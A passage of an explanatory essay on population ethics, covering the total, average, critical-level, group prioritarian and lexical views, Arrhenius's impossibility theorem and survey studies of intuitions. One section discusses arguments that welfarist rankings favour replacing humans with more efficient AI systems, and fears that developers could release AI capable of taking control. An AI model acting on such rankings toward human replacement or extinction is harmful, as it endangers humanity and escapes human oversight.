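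Spears and Budolfson prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers complete, transitive rankings that treat people alike and meet two further conditions. One is that a fixed group has less and less influence on the overall assessment as an equally well-off population around it grows. The other concerns populations in which everyone has the same wellbeing, and a ranking meets it if, for example, it places all such populations with wellbeing above zero ahead of all those with wellbeing below zero. Any such ranking implies even the very repugnant conclusion for some unaffected group. The total and average views meet these conditions, as do the usual forms of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

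The worst-off rule and critical-level views fall outside this theorem. To include them, Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who exist anyway. If somebody is at −200, the worst-off rule ranks raising that person to −199.99 and creating ten lives at −100 above creating ten lives at 100. A reader, Guillaume Chauvat, asked online about negative utilitarianism and was told that versions that count only lives below zero aren't covered. Those versions also imply that making a good life better is no improvement.

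The theorem leaves room for disagreement about what counts as repugnant. Spears and Budolfson assume that if implying the original repugnant conclusion rules out a theory, implying a version with an unaffected group does too. A defender of the average view could reply that the crowd ranks higher only because it dilutes other people's misery, which is a different fault from letting quantity make up for quality. But this defence accepts that which lives are good to add can depend on people the choice doesn't affect, so it gives up separability.

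### Beings that are better at producing wellbeing

Maximizing total welfare can also mean giving all resources to whoever benefits most from them. Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of wellbeing for humans and 1,000 for some other kind of being. If humans get x units of resources and the others get y, the total is x + 1,000y, which is highest when humans get nothing. The philosopher Robert Nozick used such a being, a "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism in 1974.

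Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries" of this kind. Such minds might be cheap to run and might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time. Even if each mind benefited less and less from extra resources, that wouldn't necessarily leave any resources for humans, because someone could keep creating new digital minds instead of giving more to existing ones.

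In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) argues that nearly all views on which only wellbeing has value share this problem. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten AI systems, each with 100 times as much wellbeing. Replacing the human raises both total and average wellbeing. Prioritarianism also favors the replacement. If each life's value is the square root of its wellbeing, the ten AI systems are together worth 100 times as much as the human. Even if wellbeing above the best human level added no value, ten good lives would be worth more than one. These views therefore count each replacement as an improvement and rank a world with no humans as best.

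Strong person-affecting views, on which a world can be better only if it is better for somebody, do block the replacements. But on these views the worlds with and without humans are incomparable, so keeping humans isn't better either.

Hong assumes that AI systems can have wellbeing but calls this an open question. The argument also ranks populations without considering how they come about, so someone who thinks it is wrong to kill or displace people for the greater good can accept the ranking and still oppose replacing humanity.

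### Group prioritarianism

Hong's solution is to give extra weight to worse-off groups. The rule first adds up wellbeing within each group, and then scores a world as

g(W_humans) + g(W_AI)

where g is a function that rises more slowly as a group's wellbeing grows. If g is the square root and AI systems are 1,000 times as efficient, the best split gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, the same share that Shulman and Bostrom had suggested. If g is the logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the AI systems are.

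The logarithmic version is Nash welfare with two groups in place of two people. The difference in efficiency therefore doesn't affect the split, and no gain to one group can make up for the other having zero wellbeing. With the square root, such a gain can make up for it, but humans get very little. How much humanity gets therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of g, which Hong doesn't claim to have settled.

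The rule also depends on what counts as a group. It becomes the total view if everyone is in one group, and ordinary prioritarianism if each person is in a separate group. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in wellbeing, but argues that our judgements about fair distribution must partly decide which groups count. This makes the rule hard to use when people disagree about those judgements.

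Splitting a group can also raise the score. Under the square root, one group with a wellbeing of 1,000 scores about 32, while two groups with 500 each score about 45. Slightly oppressing bald people, so that they became a separate group, could then seem to improve the world. Hong blocks this by making worlds with different groups incomparable, but under this rule creating an oppressed group no longer makes the world worse either. A world with only humans also becomes incomparable to one that humans share with AI systems, so the rule gives no reason for or against creating such systems.

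The rule can also favour a small elite over a much larger population of poor people. Suppose a few royals have a total wellbeing of 1,000, and a vast population with lives barely worth living has a total of 1 million. With a sharply curved function such as g(W) = −1/W, adding one royal with a wellbeing of 10 raises the score about 20 times as much as doubling the wellbeing of the whole poor population. The square root and the logarithm don't give this result here. Hong considers changing how wellbeing is added up within groups, but is also willing to accept such cases, because a rule that always favoured the masses might require humans to give everything to insects.

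### The dispute over AI developers

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, brought the concern about replacement to a wider audience in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues that total utilitarianism is far more common among people who develop AI than among the public, and that it could lead them to risk human extinction. He accepts that many of them may not want humans to disappear, but worries that they may have to choose between protecting humanity and allowing an enormous amount of AI wellbeing. If voters decided to limit AI's power, for example, a developer who thought this would waste a vast future might release systems capable of taking control.

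As evidence, the essay points to senior staff at several AI companies with ties to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and ties to a movement are weak evidence of what somebody would do in such a dilemma. *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) makes the related argument that utilitarians at AI companies could persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would then provide an excuse to give human needs lower priority.

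Defenders answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum. One reply was that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems may have no wellbeing, may suffer, or may fail to create a good future. Another was that an AI system with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anybody's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted flourishing AI successors would first have to work out how to align them.

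These are good reasons for a utilitarian to be cautious today, but they depend on uncertainty about AI. If it became clear that AI systems were reliably happier than humans and needed fewer resources, the total view would give humans no special protection. A more basic reply was that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute the principle behind it. Slave owners would also have disliked the conclusion that impartiality required them to free their slaves.

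Hendrycks proposes an alternative, Eigenism, which weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This protects humanity by giving up impartiality. Critics in the discussion asked whether it would also justify favouring people of one's own sex, race or nation, but Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. One critic read a table in the Eigenism paper as giving a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

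## Average and critical-level welfare: more people are not better as such

The average view ranks populations by wellbeing per person, so ten lives at 100 are better than any number of lives at 0.01. This avoids the total view's repugnant conclusion. It also fits how people usually judge living standards. Few would say a country was doing better just because its population had doubled while everyone stayed as well off as before.

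The average view also gives less weight to the size of the future. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view it is never better, because the average would stay below 1.5, whereas raising everyone would bring it to 2.

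Still, the view has few defenders. Tarsney and Thomas name Harsanyi as one of them, but describe it as often discussed and rarely endorsed.

### Higher averages in worse worlds

Suppose three people have wellbeing (10, 10, 1). The average is 7, but it would be 10 without the third person. Average welfare therefore implies that it would have been better if the third person had never existed, although their life is worth living and they make nobody worse off. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, killing the third person wouldn't remove them from it, and would probably lower it by shortening their life. But an average that covers only the people alive at the moment doesn't rule out killing them.

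The average view has a worse problem when people are added. If ten people have welfare 10, adding one person at −5 lowers the average to 8.64, while adding twenty people at 5 lowers it to 6.67. The average view therefore ranks adding one bad life above adding twenty good ones. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, named this the sadistic conclusion, which says that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good lives, even when the existing people are equally well off either way.

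When the average is below zero, adding bad lives can count as an improvement. Parfit described a hell in which tyrants torment nearly everyone and truthfully tell their victims that any children they have will suffer slightly less. If ten people at −100 have ten children at −90, the average rises from −100 to −95, although total suffering nearly doubles.

The average welfare of an empty population is 0/0, which is undefined, so the average view doesn't determine whether a world full of misery is worse than an empty one. Tarsney and Thomas leave empty worlds out of their analysis for this reason.

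Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise that resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. It multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but never passes a ceiling. In Arrhenius's example, the first person adds 1 to this multiplier and each further person adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, so it is 1.9 for two people and 2.71 for three. Suppose one person has a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives 2.71 × 34, or about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94, so the compromise also implies the sadistic conclusion.

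The philosopher Theodore Sider tried discounting individual people instead. Among those with good lives, the best-off person counts fully, the next counts for less, and so on. Adding a good life then never makes things worse, but the rule favours inequality. If each person counts half as much as the one above, (10, 10) scores 15 and (13, 5) scores 15.5, although the second pair has less total wellbeing. Sider rejected the rule for this reason.

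### The critical level

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson took a different approach. They kept the separability of the total view, so that unaffected people don't influence the ranking, but raised the level of wellbeing at which a new life counts as a gain. Their rule follows from three assumptions:

- Populations of the same size rank by their sums.
- People whose lives are the same under both options make no difference to the ranking.
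- For at least one population, there is a level c at which adding a life makes things neither better nor worse.

By the second assumption, c must be the same for every population, because we can swap the people who are already there for any others without changing the comparison. This lets us compare populations of different sizes. Suppose X has three people and Y has five. Adding two people at c to X gives a population that is exactly as good as X and the same size as Y. So X is better than Y if X's sum plus 2c is greater than Y's sum. Subtracting 5c from both sides leaves X's sum minus 3c on one side and Y's sum minus 5c on the other. The general rule is to maximise

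Σ(u_i − c) = Σu_i − nc

where n is the number of people. An empty population scores zero.

The rule is the total view with the zero point moved up by c. This can change the ranking only when n varies, because with n fixed every option loses the same amount. If c is 5, ten people at 100 lose 50 points and score 950. The 100,001 people at 0.01, who had a slightly higher total, lose 500,005 points and score about −499,005. The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion by ranking this large population below having nobody at all.

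### Where to put the critical level

If c is at the neutral level, the rule is the total view, which implies the repugnant conclusion. If c is higher, the rule implies the sadistic conclusion. For example, with a neutral level of 0 and c at 5, adding one person at −5 lowers the score by 10 points, while adding twenty people at 4 lowers it by 20.

Arrhenius shows the stronger result that, however terrible a population is, critical-level welfare ranks some population of people with lives worth living below it. With a critical level of 5, ten people in agony at −100 score −1,050, but 1,051 people at 4 score −1,051.

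The critical-level rule can rank one population below another even when everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. Suppose c is 5, and compare ten people at 1 with thirty people at 3. The larger population has higher total and average welfare, but it scores 30 × (3 − 5) = −60, while the smaller one scores 10 × (1 − 5) = −40.

Setting c below the neutral level reverses the problem. If c is −5, a person at −1 adds 4 points, so enough people with slightly bad lives would be better than any population of wonderful lives.

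Raising c also doesn't entirely remove the repugnant conclusion. With c at 5, it takes 95,001 people at 5.01 to outrank ten people at 100. The better a life at 5.01 is, the easier this is to accept, but a higher c also means that better lives count as losses.

Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, objects to the sharpness of the critical level. A long and turbulent life, with great joys and terrible lows, could come out just above that level, and the pain of one hangnail could push it just below. A single life without the hangnail would then be better than any number of lives with it. It is hard to believe that a hangnail could matter so much in a life like that.

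### A range instead of a level

Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range. One population is then at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. In Thornley's example, the range runs from 0 to 4. One person at 5 scores 5 if the critical level is 0 and 1 if it is 4. Three people at 2 score 6 and −6. Neither population is at least as good as the other, so they are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome defends a version in which it is indeterminate where in the range the critical level lies.

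If the range starts at the neutral level, adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones, because the good lives always score higher when c is 0. But the view often doesn't rank adding the good lives as better either. When c is 4, adding twenty people at 1 lowers the total by 60 points, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by only 9. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion in the same way, ranking the 100,001 people at 0.01 neither above nor below the ten people at 100.

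Thornley's most serious objection builds on a point of Broome's. Adding lives within the range is supposed to be neutral, but these lives can cancel out real losses. Suppose one person falls from 20 to −100 and 61 people at 2 come into existence. The new population scores 22 when c is 0, compared with 20 for the original, but it scores far lower than the original when c is 4. The two populations are therefore incommensurable, and the view doesn't imply that the change was bad. The same is true if a billion existing people fall from bliss into agony, as long as enough new people appear. If the range extends both above and below the level of a blank life, which contains nothing good or bad, adding enough blank lives can have this effect too.

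Lives just above the range also count very differently from lives just inside it. Suppose a life with two seconds of happiness is just above the range and a life with one second is just inside it. Then no number of one-second lives is better than a single two-second life, even if together they contain billions of times as much happiness.

Finally, the critical range has no effect on comparisons between populations of the same size, because nc cancels out. If it is hard to compare ten wonderful lives with a hundred very good ones, it is presumably also hard to compare one turbulent life with one drab life, but a critical range can explain only the first difficulty.

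### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius proved that these failures are part of a general problem. The theorem covers rankings that depend only on people's wellbeing and that can compare any two populations consistently. No such ranking meets all of the following conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population makes things worse, adding a larger number who are even worse off is at least as bad.
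- For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
- The repugnant conclusion is false.
- The sadistic conclusion is false.
- An unequal population is never better than a perfectly equal one that has the same size and a higher average.

The proof starts with an excellent population, E, that no number of barely good lives can outrank. Such a population must exist if the repugnant conclusion is false. Suppose that lives at welfare levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are barely good. We can then compare adding a few people at level 4 to E with adding many people at level 3.

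Adding a large enough crowd to E brings the average below 4. A population of the same size with everyone at 4 would then be at least as good, and E is at least as good as that population, so adding the crowd can't improve E. Adding the few people at 4 must therefore be at least as good as adding the crowd. This follows immediately if adding the few people doesn't make E worse. If it does, the second condition implies that adding the crowd is at least as bad as adding them.

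By the third condition, we can swap the few people at 4 for excellent lives and one slightly bad life, and the result is still at least as good as E with the crowd. Everyone in E and the crowd is at 3 or above, so E with the crowd is better than a population of the same size with everyone at 2. The result of the swap is therefore better than that population too.

If the sadistic conclusion is false, replacing the one bad life with many lives at 1 can't make things worse. With enough of these lives, the average falls below 2, so an equal population at 2 must be at least as good as the new one. We can choose the sizes so that this is the same equal population as before. It would then be both worse than the population with one bad life and at least as good as it, which is impossible.

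The rules discussed so far violate different conditions. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion. The average view, Ng's compromise and a positive critical level all imply the sadistic conclusion. Sider's rule can favour unequal populations. The worst-off rule violates the third condition, because under it no number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life.

One response is to accept the sadistic conclusion. Anyone who already thinks that mediocre lives make the world worse should expect enough of them to do more harm than one bad life. This makes the conclusion less surprising when people are added to an excellent population. The response is much less convincing when a population containing only people in agony ranks above one containing only people with lives worth living.

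Another response, given by critical-range views, is that some pairs of populations cannot be compared. Arrhenius agrees that the proof then fails, but asks why someone who cares only about wellbeing, and thinks it can be compared between people, could not compare an excellent population with a barely good one.

Thornley offers a possible reason. Suppose a child has to eat a hundred peas to get some jelly, and the trade seems neither worth making nor worth refusing. Taking away one pea doesn't make it clearly worth making. If the exchange rate between goods and bads is imprecise even within one life, many lives will be incommensurable, and so will many populations, even those of the same size. Thornley argues that this view avoids every form of the sadistic conclusion and the worst cases in which neutral lives cancel out losses. It does so by leaving many comparisons unsettled, which makes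 it harder to use as an objective for a program that has to pick one option.

### Avoiding both conclusions

Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives a rule that can compare any two populations and implies neither conclusion. It adds two terms:

W = f(Σ g(u_i)) + (Π u_i)^(1/n)

The function g gives gains for worse-off people at least as much weight as gains for better-off people, and f rises with the sum but never passes a ceiling. The second term is the geometric mean, which Sakamoto sets to zero if anyone's welfare is at or below zero.

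Suppose that g leaves utilities unchanged and f is the arctangent, which never exceeds about 1.57. Ten people at 100 score about 101.57. People at 0.01 can never score more than about 1.58, however many there are, because the first term is bounded and the geometric mean is only 0.01. The rule therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding good lives raises the first term and leaves the geometric mean at zero or above, while adding bad lives lowers the first term and reduces the geometric mean to zero.

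The drawback is that a person at zero has the same veto as under the product rule. If one person at zero joins the ten people at 100, the score drops from 101.57 to 1.57, and even raising the others to a billion each can't bring it above 1.58. Sakamoto therefore gives up the principle that large enough gains to everyone else can make up for adding a person at zero. The rule also fails Arrhenius's third condition. If a thousand people are already at 100, the rule ranks adding any number of excellent lives and one life at −1 as worse than adding the same number of lives at 0.01.

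Sakamoto proves that the principle is not easy to keep. If the sadistic conclusion is false, adding people just above zero is at least as good as adding people just below it, however many are added in each case. If small changes in wellbeing also never make the ranking jump, adding one person at zero must be exactly as good as adding a million. So if benefits to others can make up for adding one person at zero, the same benefits can make up for adding a million. Sharing the total wellbeing equally among everyone should be at least as good as leaving it unequal, but with enough people this leaves everyone barely above zero, which is the repugnant conclusion.

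Sakamoto doesn't recommend the rule. One person at zero could ruin a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people, which Sakamoto considers unacceptable.

### Counting the worst-off first

Rank-discounted views also limit how much extra people can add. They rank people from worst-off to best-off and give each person less weight than the one before. In a simple version of Asheim and Zuber's rule, the worst-off person's wellbeing is multiplied by 0.9, the next person's by 0.81, the next by 0.729, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 9. Ten people with wellbeing of 100 therefore score about 586, while no number of people at 0.01 can score more than 0.09.

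This version also implies the sadistic conclusion. Adding two people at 1 to the ten lowers the score to about 477, because the new people get the largest weights and everyone else gets smaller ones. Adding one person at −1 lowers it only to about 527.

Tarsney and Thomas point out a stranger result, which they call the Snobbish Conclusion. Adding one excellent life can make things worse, and no number of even better lives can make up for it. Suppose a hundred people are at 100 and somebody at 99.9 joins them. The score falls from about 899.98 to 899.89. Adding people at 200 then helps very little, because they come last in the ranking, where the weights are tiny. Even an unlimited number of them would raise the score only to about 899.93.

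### When most people are outside the choice

The average view and the critical-level rule seem very different, but Tarsney and Thomas show that they give nearly the same answers when most people are unaffected by a choice. Suppose there is a background population of N people with an average wellbeing of c, and a choice determines the wellbeing of n others. The overall average is

c + Σ(u_i − c) / (N + n)

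where the sum covers only the n people. When N is much larger than n under every option, the denominator hardly changes, so the option with the highest average is the one with the highest Σ(u_i − c). This is the critical-level rule, with the critical level at the background average.

The background population doesn't always have to be very large to reverse the average view's ranking. In the earlier choice between raising ten billion people from 1 to 2 and creating new people at 1.5, suppose there would be a trillion new people. If nobody else exists, the average view favours raising the existing people. With 3.5 billion background people at an average wellbeing of zero, the averages become about 1.48 for raising the existing people and 1.49 for creating new ones, so the view favours creating new people.

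Real background populations are larger than that. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 100 billion wild mammals and 10 trillion fish are alive today. Many more beings may live in parts of the universe that we can never affect. If all of them count, a supporter of the average view may have to care about the size of the future population almost as much as a supporter of the total view does.

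As the background grows, Ng's compromise also approaches the critical-level rule, and several views that subtract a penalty for inequality approach prioritarianism. The rank-discounted rule above is an exception, because with a large background it gives almost absolute priority to whoever is worse off.

These results make the average view harder to defend. Its critical level ends up depending on facts such as how well fish live, rather than on anyone's choice. If the background average is −1, adding people at −0.5 counts as an improvement, as in Parfit's hell. If the average is 5, adding people at 4 counts as a loss. A defender could average over future people only, and Tarsney and Thomas accept that this makes their argument harder to apply. But the average would still include distant beings in the future, and the defender would have to explain why people stop counting once they are dead.

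### What people say when asked

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how ordinary people judge populations. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some constantly feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought that about 76% had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. Those who considered how much of each person's life had to be happy gave almost the same answer, 75%.

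This could mean that people give suffering extra weight, or that torture is further below neutral than falling in love is above it. A follow-up with 356 participants tried to separate these explanations with a scale from −100 to 100, where mild feelings were at −1 and 1. Participants still wanted 72% of people to be happy when happiness and suffering were both extreme, and 65% when both were mild. Adding up the numbers on the scale would require just over half in either case.

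The same experiment suggests that people weren't adding up the numbers. If happy people are at 1 and unhappy people at −100, more than 99% have to be happy for the total to be positive, but participants asked for only 82%. If happy people are at 100 and unhappy people at −1, about 1% is enough, but they asked for 62%. Their answers moved in the right direction, but by much less than adding up the numbers would require.

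In other experiments in the series, participants favoured populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, a conclusion Parfit had considered absurd. When Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect, their preference for the higher total grew stronger, which suggests that some of the support for averages comes from quick judgements.

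Participants also thought that creating happy people was good and creating unhappy people was bad. This counts against the idea that adding a happy person is neutral, which is one of the main attractions of a critical range. Earlier surveys by the economist Dean Spears were less clear. When Spears asked people to rank populations, 46% thought that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, but only 35% thought so when the lives were merely good. For bad lives, 69% preferred the smaller population. Some comments mentioned overpopulation, so participants may not have been judging wellbeing alone.

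The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to review the experiments. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the finding about creating happy people, and expects that people would answer differently if they had an option that avoided the repugnant conclusion.

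## Lexical thresholds: some losses no sum can outweigh

The total view implies that sparing enough people a mild headache could justify torturing someone for years. Critical-level views imply the same, because they also rank options by total welfare when the population is fixed.

Many people reject that trade however many headaches are involved. Raising the number from a million to a trillion doesn't obviously make it more acceptable, since none of the trillion people suffers more than a headache. A lexical view builds this judgement into its ranking. It orders outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

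The same judgement can arise within one life. In a book published posthumously in 1927, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of knowledge, virtue and love with the life of an oyster-like creature that has slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought the second life would be better if it lasted long enough, but expected many people to find this repugnant. We can't avoid his conclusion by saying that pleasure becomes less valuable as it accumulates, because a creature with no memory can't get bored, so the second half of its life seems to add as much as the first.

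### Wellbeing as two numbers

Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, keeps the total view but gives each life two numbers, (i, t). The first measures important goods, which might include knowledge and friendship. The second measures trivial goods, such as mild pleasures. A population's total is found by adding up each number separately. In the simplest version, (i₁, t₁) is at least as good as (i₂, t₂) if

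i₁ > i₂, or i₁ = i₂ and t₁ ≥ t₂

Suppose an excellent life has value (1, 0) and a barely good life has value (0, 1). Ten excellent lives total (10, 0), and a billion barely good lives total (0, 1,000,000,000). The ten are better, and adding more barely good lives never changes this, because the first number in their total stays at zero. The view therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion. It is also separable, like the ordinary total view.

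The repugnant conclusion could return if important goods came in tiny amounts, because a vast population whose members each had a trace of them would outrank a small one whose members had plenty. Nebel answers that some important goods, such as having an autonomous life, may be all-or-nothing. Others may require a combination of things, such as close relationships, understanding and accomplishment, so that any life with them is quite good. The view's success therefore depends on what makes a life go well, and Nebel accepts that it fails if only pleasure matters and enough of any pleasure can make up for the loss of any other.

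### A less extreme version

The simple version implies that even one excellent life is better than any number of barely good ones. A more moderate version says this only of a large number of excellent lives, such as ten billion, but it is hard to combine with separability. Suppose a million barely good lives are at least as good as one excellent life. Given separability, we can then replace the ten billion excellent lives one at a time, each with a million barely good lives, without making things worse. We end up with 10 quadrillion barely good lives that are at least as good as the ten billion excellent ones.

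Nebel blocks this argument by allowing some populations to be incommensurable, as critical-range views do. A million barely good lives and one excellent life may be such a pair. The revised rule has two thresholds, Δ for important goods and δ for trivial ones. Population X is at least as good as population Y if either

1. i_X − i_Y > Δ; or
2. i_X ≥ i_Y, and either t_X ≥ t_Y or (i_X − i_Y)/(t_Y − t_X) > Δ/δ.

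A large enough advantage in important goods outweighs any loss of trivial ones under the first condition, and a smaller advantage can outweigh a limited loss under the second. If Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000, one excellent life is better than 99 barely good lives, ten are better than 999, and eleven are better than any number. No number of barely good lives is better than a single excellent life, though 100 or more are incommensurable with it.

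Nebel applies this to a prisoner who will be tortured for many years. If we can either spare the prisoner a few hours of agony or cure a very large number of mild headaches, both choices are permissible. If we can spare the prisoner a whole year of torture, curing the headaches instead is wrong, however many there are.

The revised rule is easier to accept, but like a critical range, it leaves many choices unsettled. Nebel now also seriously doubts that options can be incommensurable. If they can't be, the argument about replacing lives one at a time succeeds, and a supporter who wants to keep separability must accept the extreme version.

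### Extreme suffering first

Some lexical views give priority to preventing extreme suffering rather than to creating excellent lives. Their supporters argue that agony differs in kind from mild pain, and that a trillion headaches don't add up to agony because nobody experiences the sum. They also argue that other people's pleasure does nothing to make up for a torture victim's suffering. As early as 1887, Edmund Gurney suggested that some duration of torture would be worse than any duration of moderate pain.

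Such a view can also give each option two numbers, one for extreme suffering and one for everything else, and compare options on the first number before the second. Mild pains and pleasures still matter, but only when options are equal in extreme suffering.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* also discusses a weaker position, that extreme suffering outweighs the amount of mild suffering we should actually expect to occur. Someone confident of this weaker claim may give extreme suffering more priority in practice than someone who leans towards the strict version but has serious doubts about it. The weaker claim doesn't need a lexical order. If a year of torture counted as much as a trillion headaches, preventing it would take priority whenever fewer than a trillion headaches were at stake. The weaker claim avoids many of the problems below, but it implies that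 some number of headaches would be worse than the torture.

### A chain of slightly worse lives

Lexical views are most plausible when the two kinds of life are far apart. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley connects them through a series of lives, from a wonderful one to one barely worth living. Each life differs only slightly from the one before, for example by an extra second of pain.

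Suppose that at every step, enough of the slightly worse lives would be better than any given number of the slightly better ones. Some number of the second lives in the chain would then be better than ten billion wonderful lives, some number of the third would be better than those, and so on, until enough lives barely worth living would be better than the ten billion. This is the repugnant conclusion. To avoid it, a lexical view must reject the assumption at some step. Given separability, no number of lives just after that step is better than even one life just before it.

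This leaves two options. If any two populations can be compared, a single life is better than any number of lives that contain one more second of pain. If some can't be compared, enough of the slightly worse lives are incommensurable with the single life, but no number of them is better than it. Ordinary cases of incommensurability don't work this way. Suppose one job requires 40 hours a week and another requires a minute less. A higher salary for the 40-hour job might make the two hard to compare, but an even higher salary would make it clearly better.

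Nebel replies that a small physical difference can make a large difference in value if it removes somebody's last capacity for love or accomplishment. The boundary between excellent lives and others may also be vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If this puzzle doesn't show that there are no heaps, the chain of small differences doesn't show that there are no excellent lives.

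Thornley argues that the total view has a similar problem. If every life is good, neutral or bad, then somewhere in a chain that runs from a good life to a bad one, one extra second of pain must turn a good life into one that isn't good, just as a hangnail could push a life below the critical level. If the boundary is instead a range of lives that are neither good nor bad, then for any heaven and any hell, however large, some number of these lives is neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell. Thornley concludes that the chain gives us little reason to prefer the total view.

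The parallel between zero and a lexical threshold is weaker when other benefits must be weighed too. On the total view, a life just above zero might score 0.001 and one just below it −0.001, so a small benefit to anyone else can outweigh the difference. On a strict lexical view, no amount of trivial goods can outweigh the difference between a life just above the threshold and one just below it. A small error in placing the threshold could therefore matter far more than an equally small error in placing zero.

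### Good and bad lives together

The philosopher Calvin Baker argues against lexical views by combining good and bad lives in one population. These views can put a threshold among good lives, bad lives, or both.

Suppose there is a threshold among good lives but not among bad ones. Some number of heavenly lives, say a million, is then better than any number of barely good lives. Since enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones, the million heavenly lives can too. And since there is no threshold among bad lives, for any number of hellish lives, some larger number of barely bad lives is worse. So a world with a million heavenly lives is good however many hellish lives it also contains. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion.

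If only bad lives have a threshold, enough hellish lives make a world bad, however many heavenly lives it contains. Baker finds this view more plausible, but it has a troubling implication when the future is uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future will contain a million hellish lives and a 99% chance that it will contain a trillion heavenly lives and no hellish ones. The expected number of hellish lives is 10,000, and no expected number of heavenly lives can outweigh them. On this view, immediate, painless extinction would therefore be better than risking that future.

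Someone can accept this ranking and still think it wrong to end humanity, as with Hong's argument about replacing humans. A program that always chooses the highest-ranked outcome would have no rule against ending humanity unless someone added one.

Putting thresholds on both sides avoids these two results, but it still implies that a world with one heavenly life and 10 trillion barely bad lives is not a bad world. Another option is to deny that any number of barely good lives can make up for even one barely bad life. Baker calls this ad hoc, because each barely good life is supposed to make the world better.

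Baker's argument against a threshold among bad lives relies on a chain like Thornley's, so someone who accepts Nebel's reply about vagueness can keep both thresholds. They must still accept that the one heavenly life keeps the world from being bad.

### A small chance of crossing the line

In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolute moral rules face problems when outcomes are uncertain. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer extends the argument to any view on which some reasons outweigh any amount of a lesser good.

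If any chance of a loss beyond the threshold takes priority, lesser goods almost never count. Driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers carries a tiny chance of killing someone, so relieving any number of headaches could not justify the trip. If only certain losses take priority, the rule almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

The obvious compromise is to give absolute priority to avoiding a grave harm only when its probability is above a cutoff, say 1%, and to allow smaller risks if the benefits are large enough. Suppose there are a hundred independent acts, each with large benefits and a 0.9% chance of causing the harm. Any two of them together carry a risk of about 1.8%, which is already above the cutoff. If all hundred are done, the chance that at least one causes the harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. The rule therefore forbids doing them all, even though it allows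 each act whether or not the others go ahead.

One reply is to apply the cutoff to the whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on a criminal justice system that must never knowingly punish the innocent. Keeping the chance of any wrongful conviction below 1% over a million convictions would require each defendant's chance of innocence to be about one in 100 million. If each jury counted only its own past risks, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

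Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. With a cutoff of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But given ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, the soldier may pick one at random and destroy it, because no inhabitant's risk exceeds 10%.

Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight W, one with probability p has weight p × W. The hundred acts then have a total weight of 0.9W, whether the planner assesses them singly or together. This approach gives up lexical priority, although W can be very large.

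Nebel's version with incommensurability instead applies its two thresholds to expected amounts. Suppose Δ is 10 and each of two projects has a 40% chance of producing 20 units of important goods. Each has an expected value of 8 units, so someone may either fund it or spend the money on enough trivial benefits. Their combined expected value is 16 units, so funding both is required if the alternative is to spend everything on trivial benefits. Nebel compares this to promising cookies to two children. Someone who has already eaten one cookie may do no further wrong by eating the other.

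This version never forbids an act and then requires it as part of a pair. However, it always permits someone to pursue an important good instead of any amount of trivial ones, however unlikely success is. Nebel admits that this seems too permissive, but notes that tiny probabilities can lead the ordinary total view to fanaticism.

### Ignoring tiny risks

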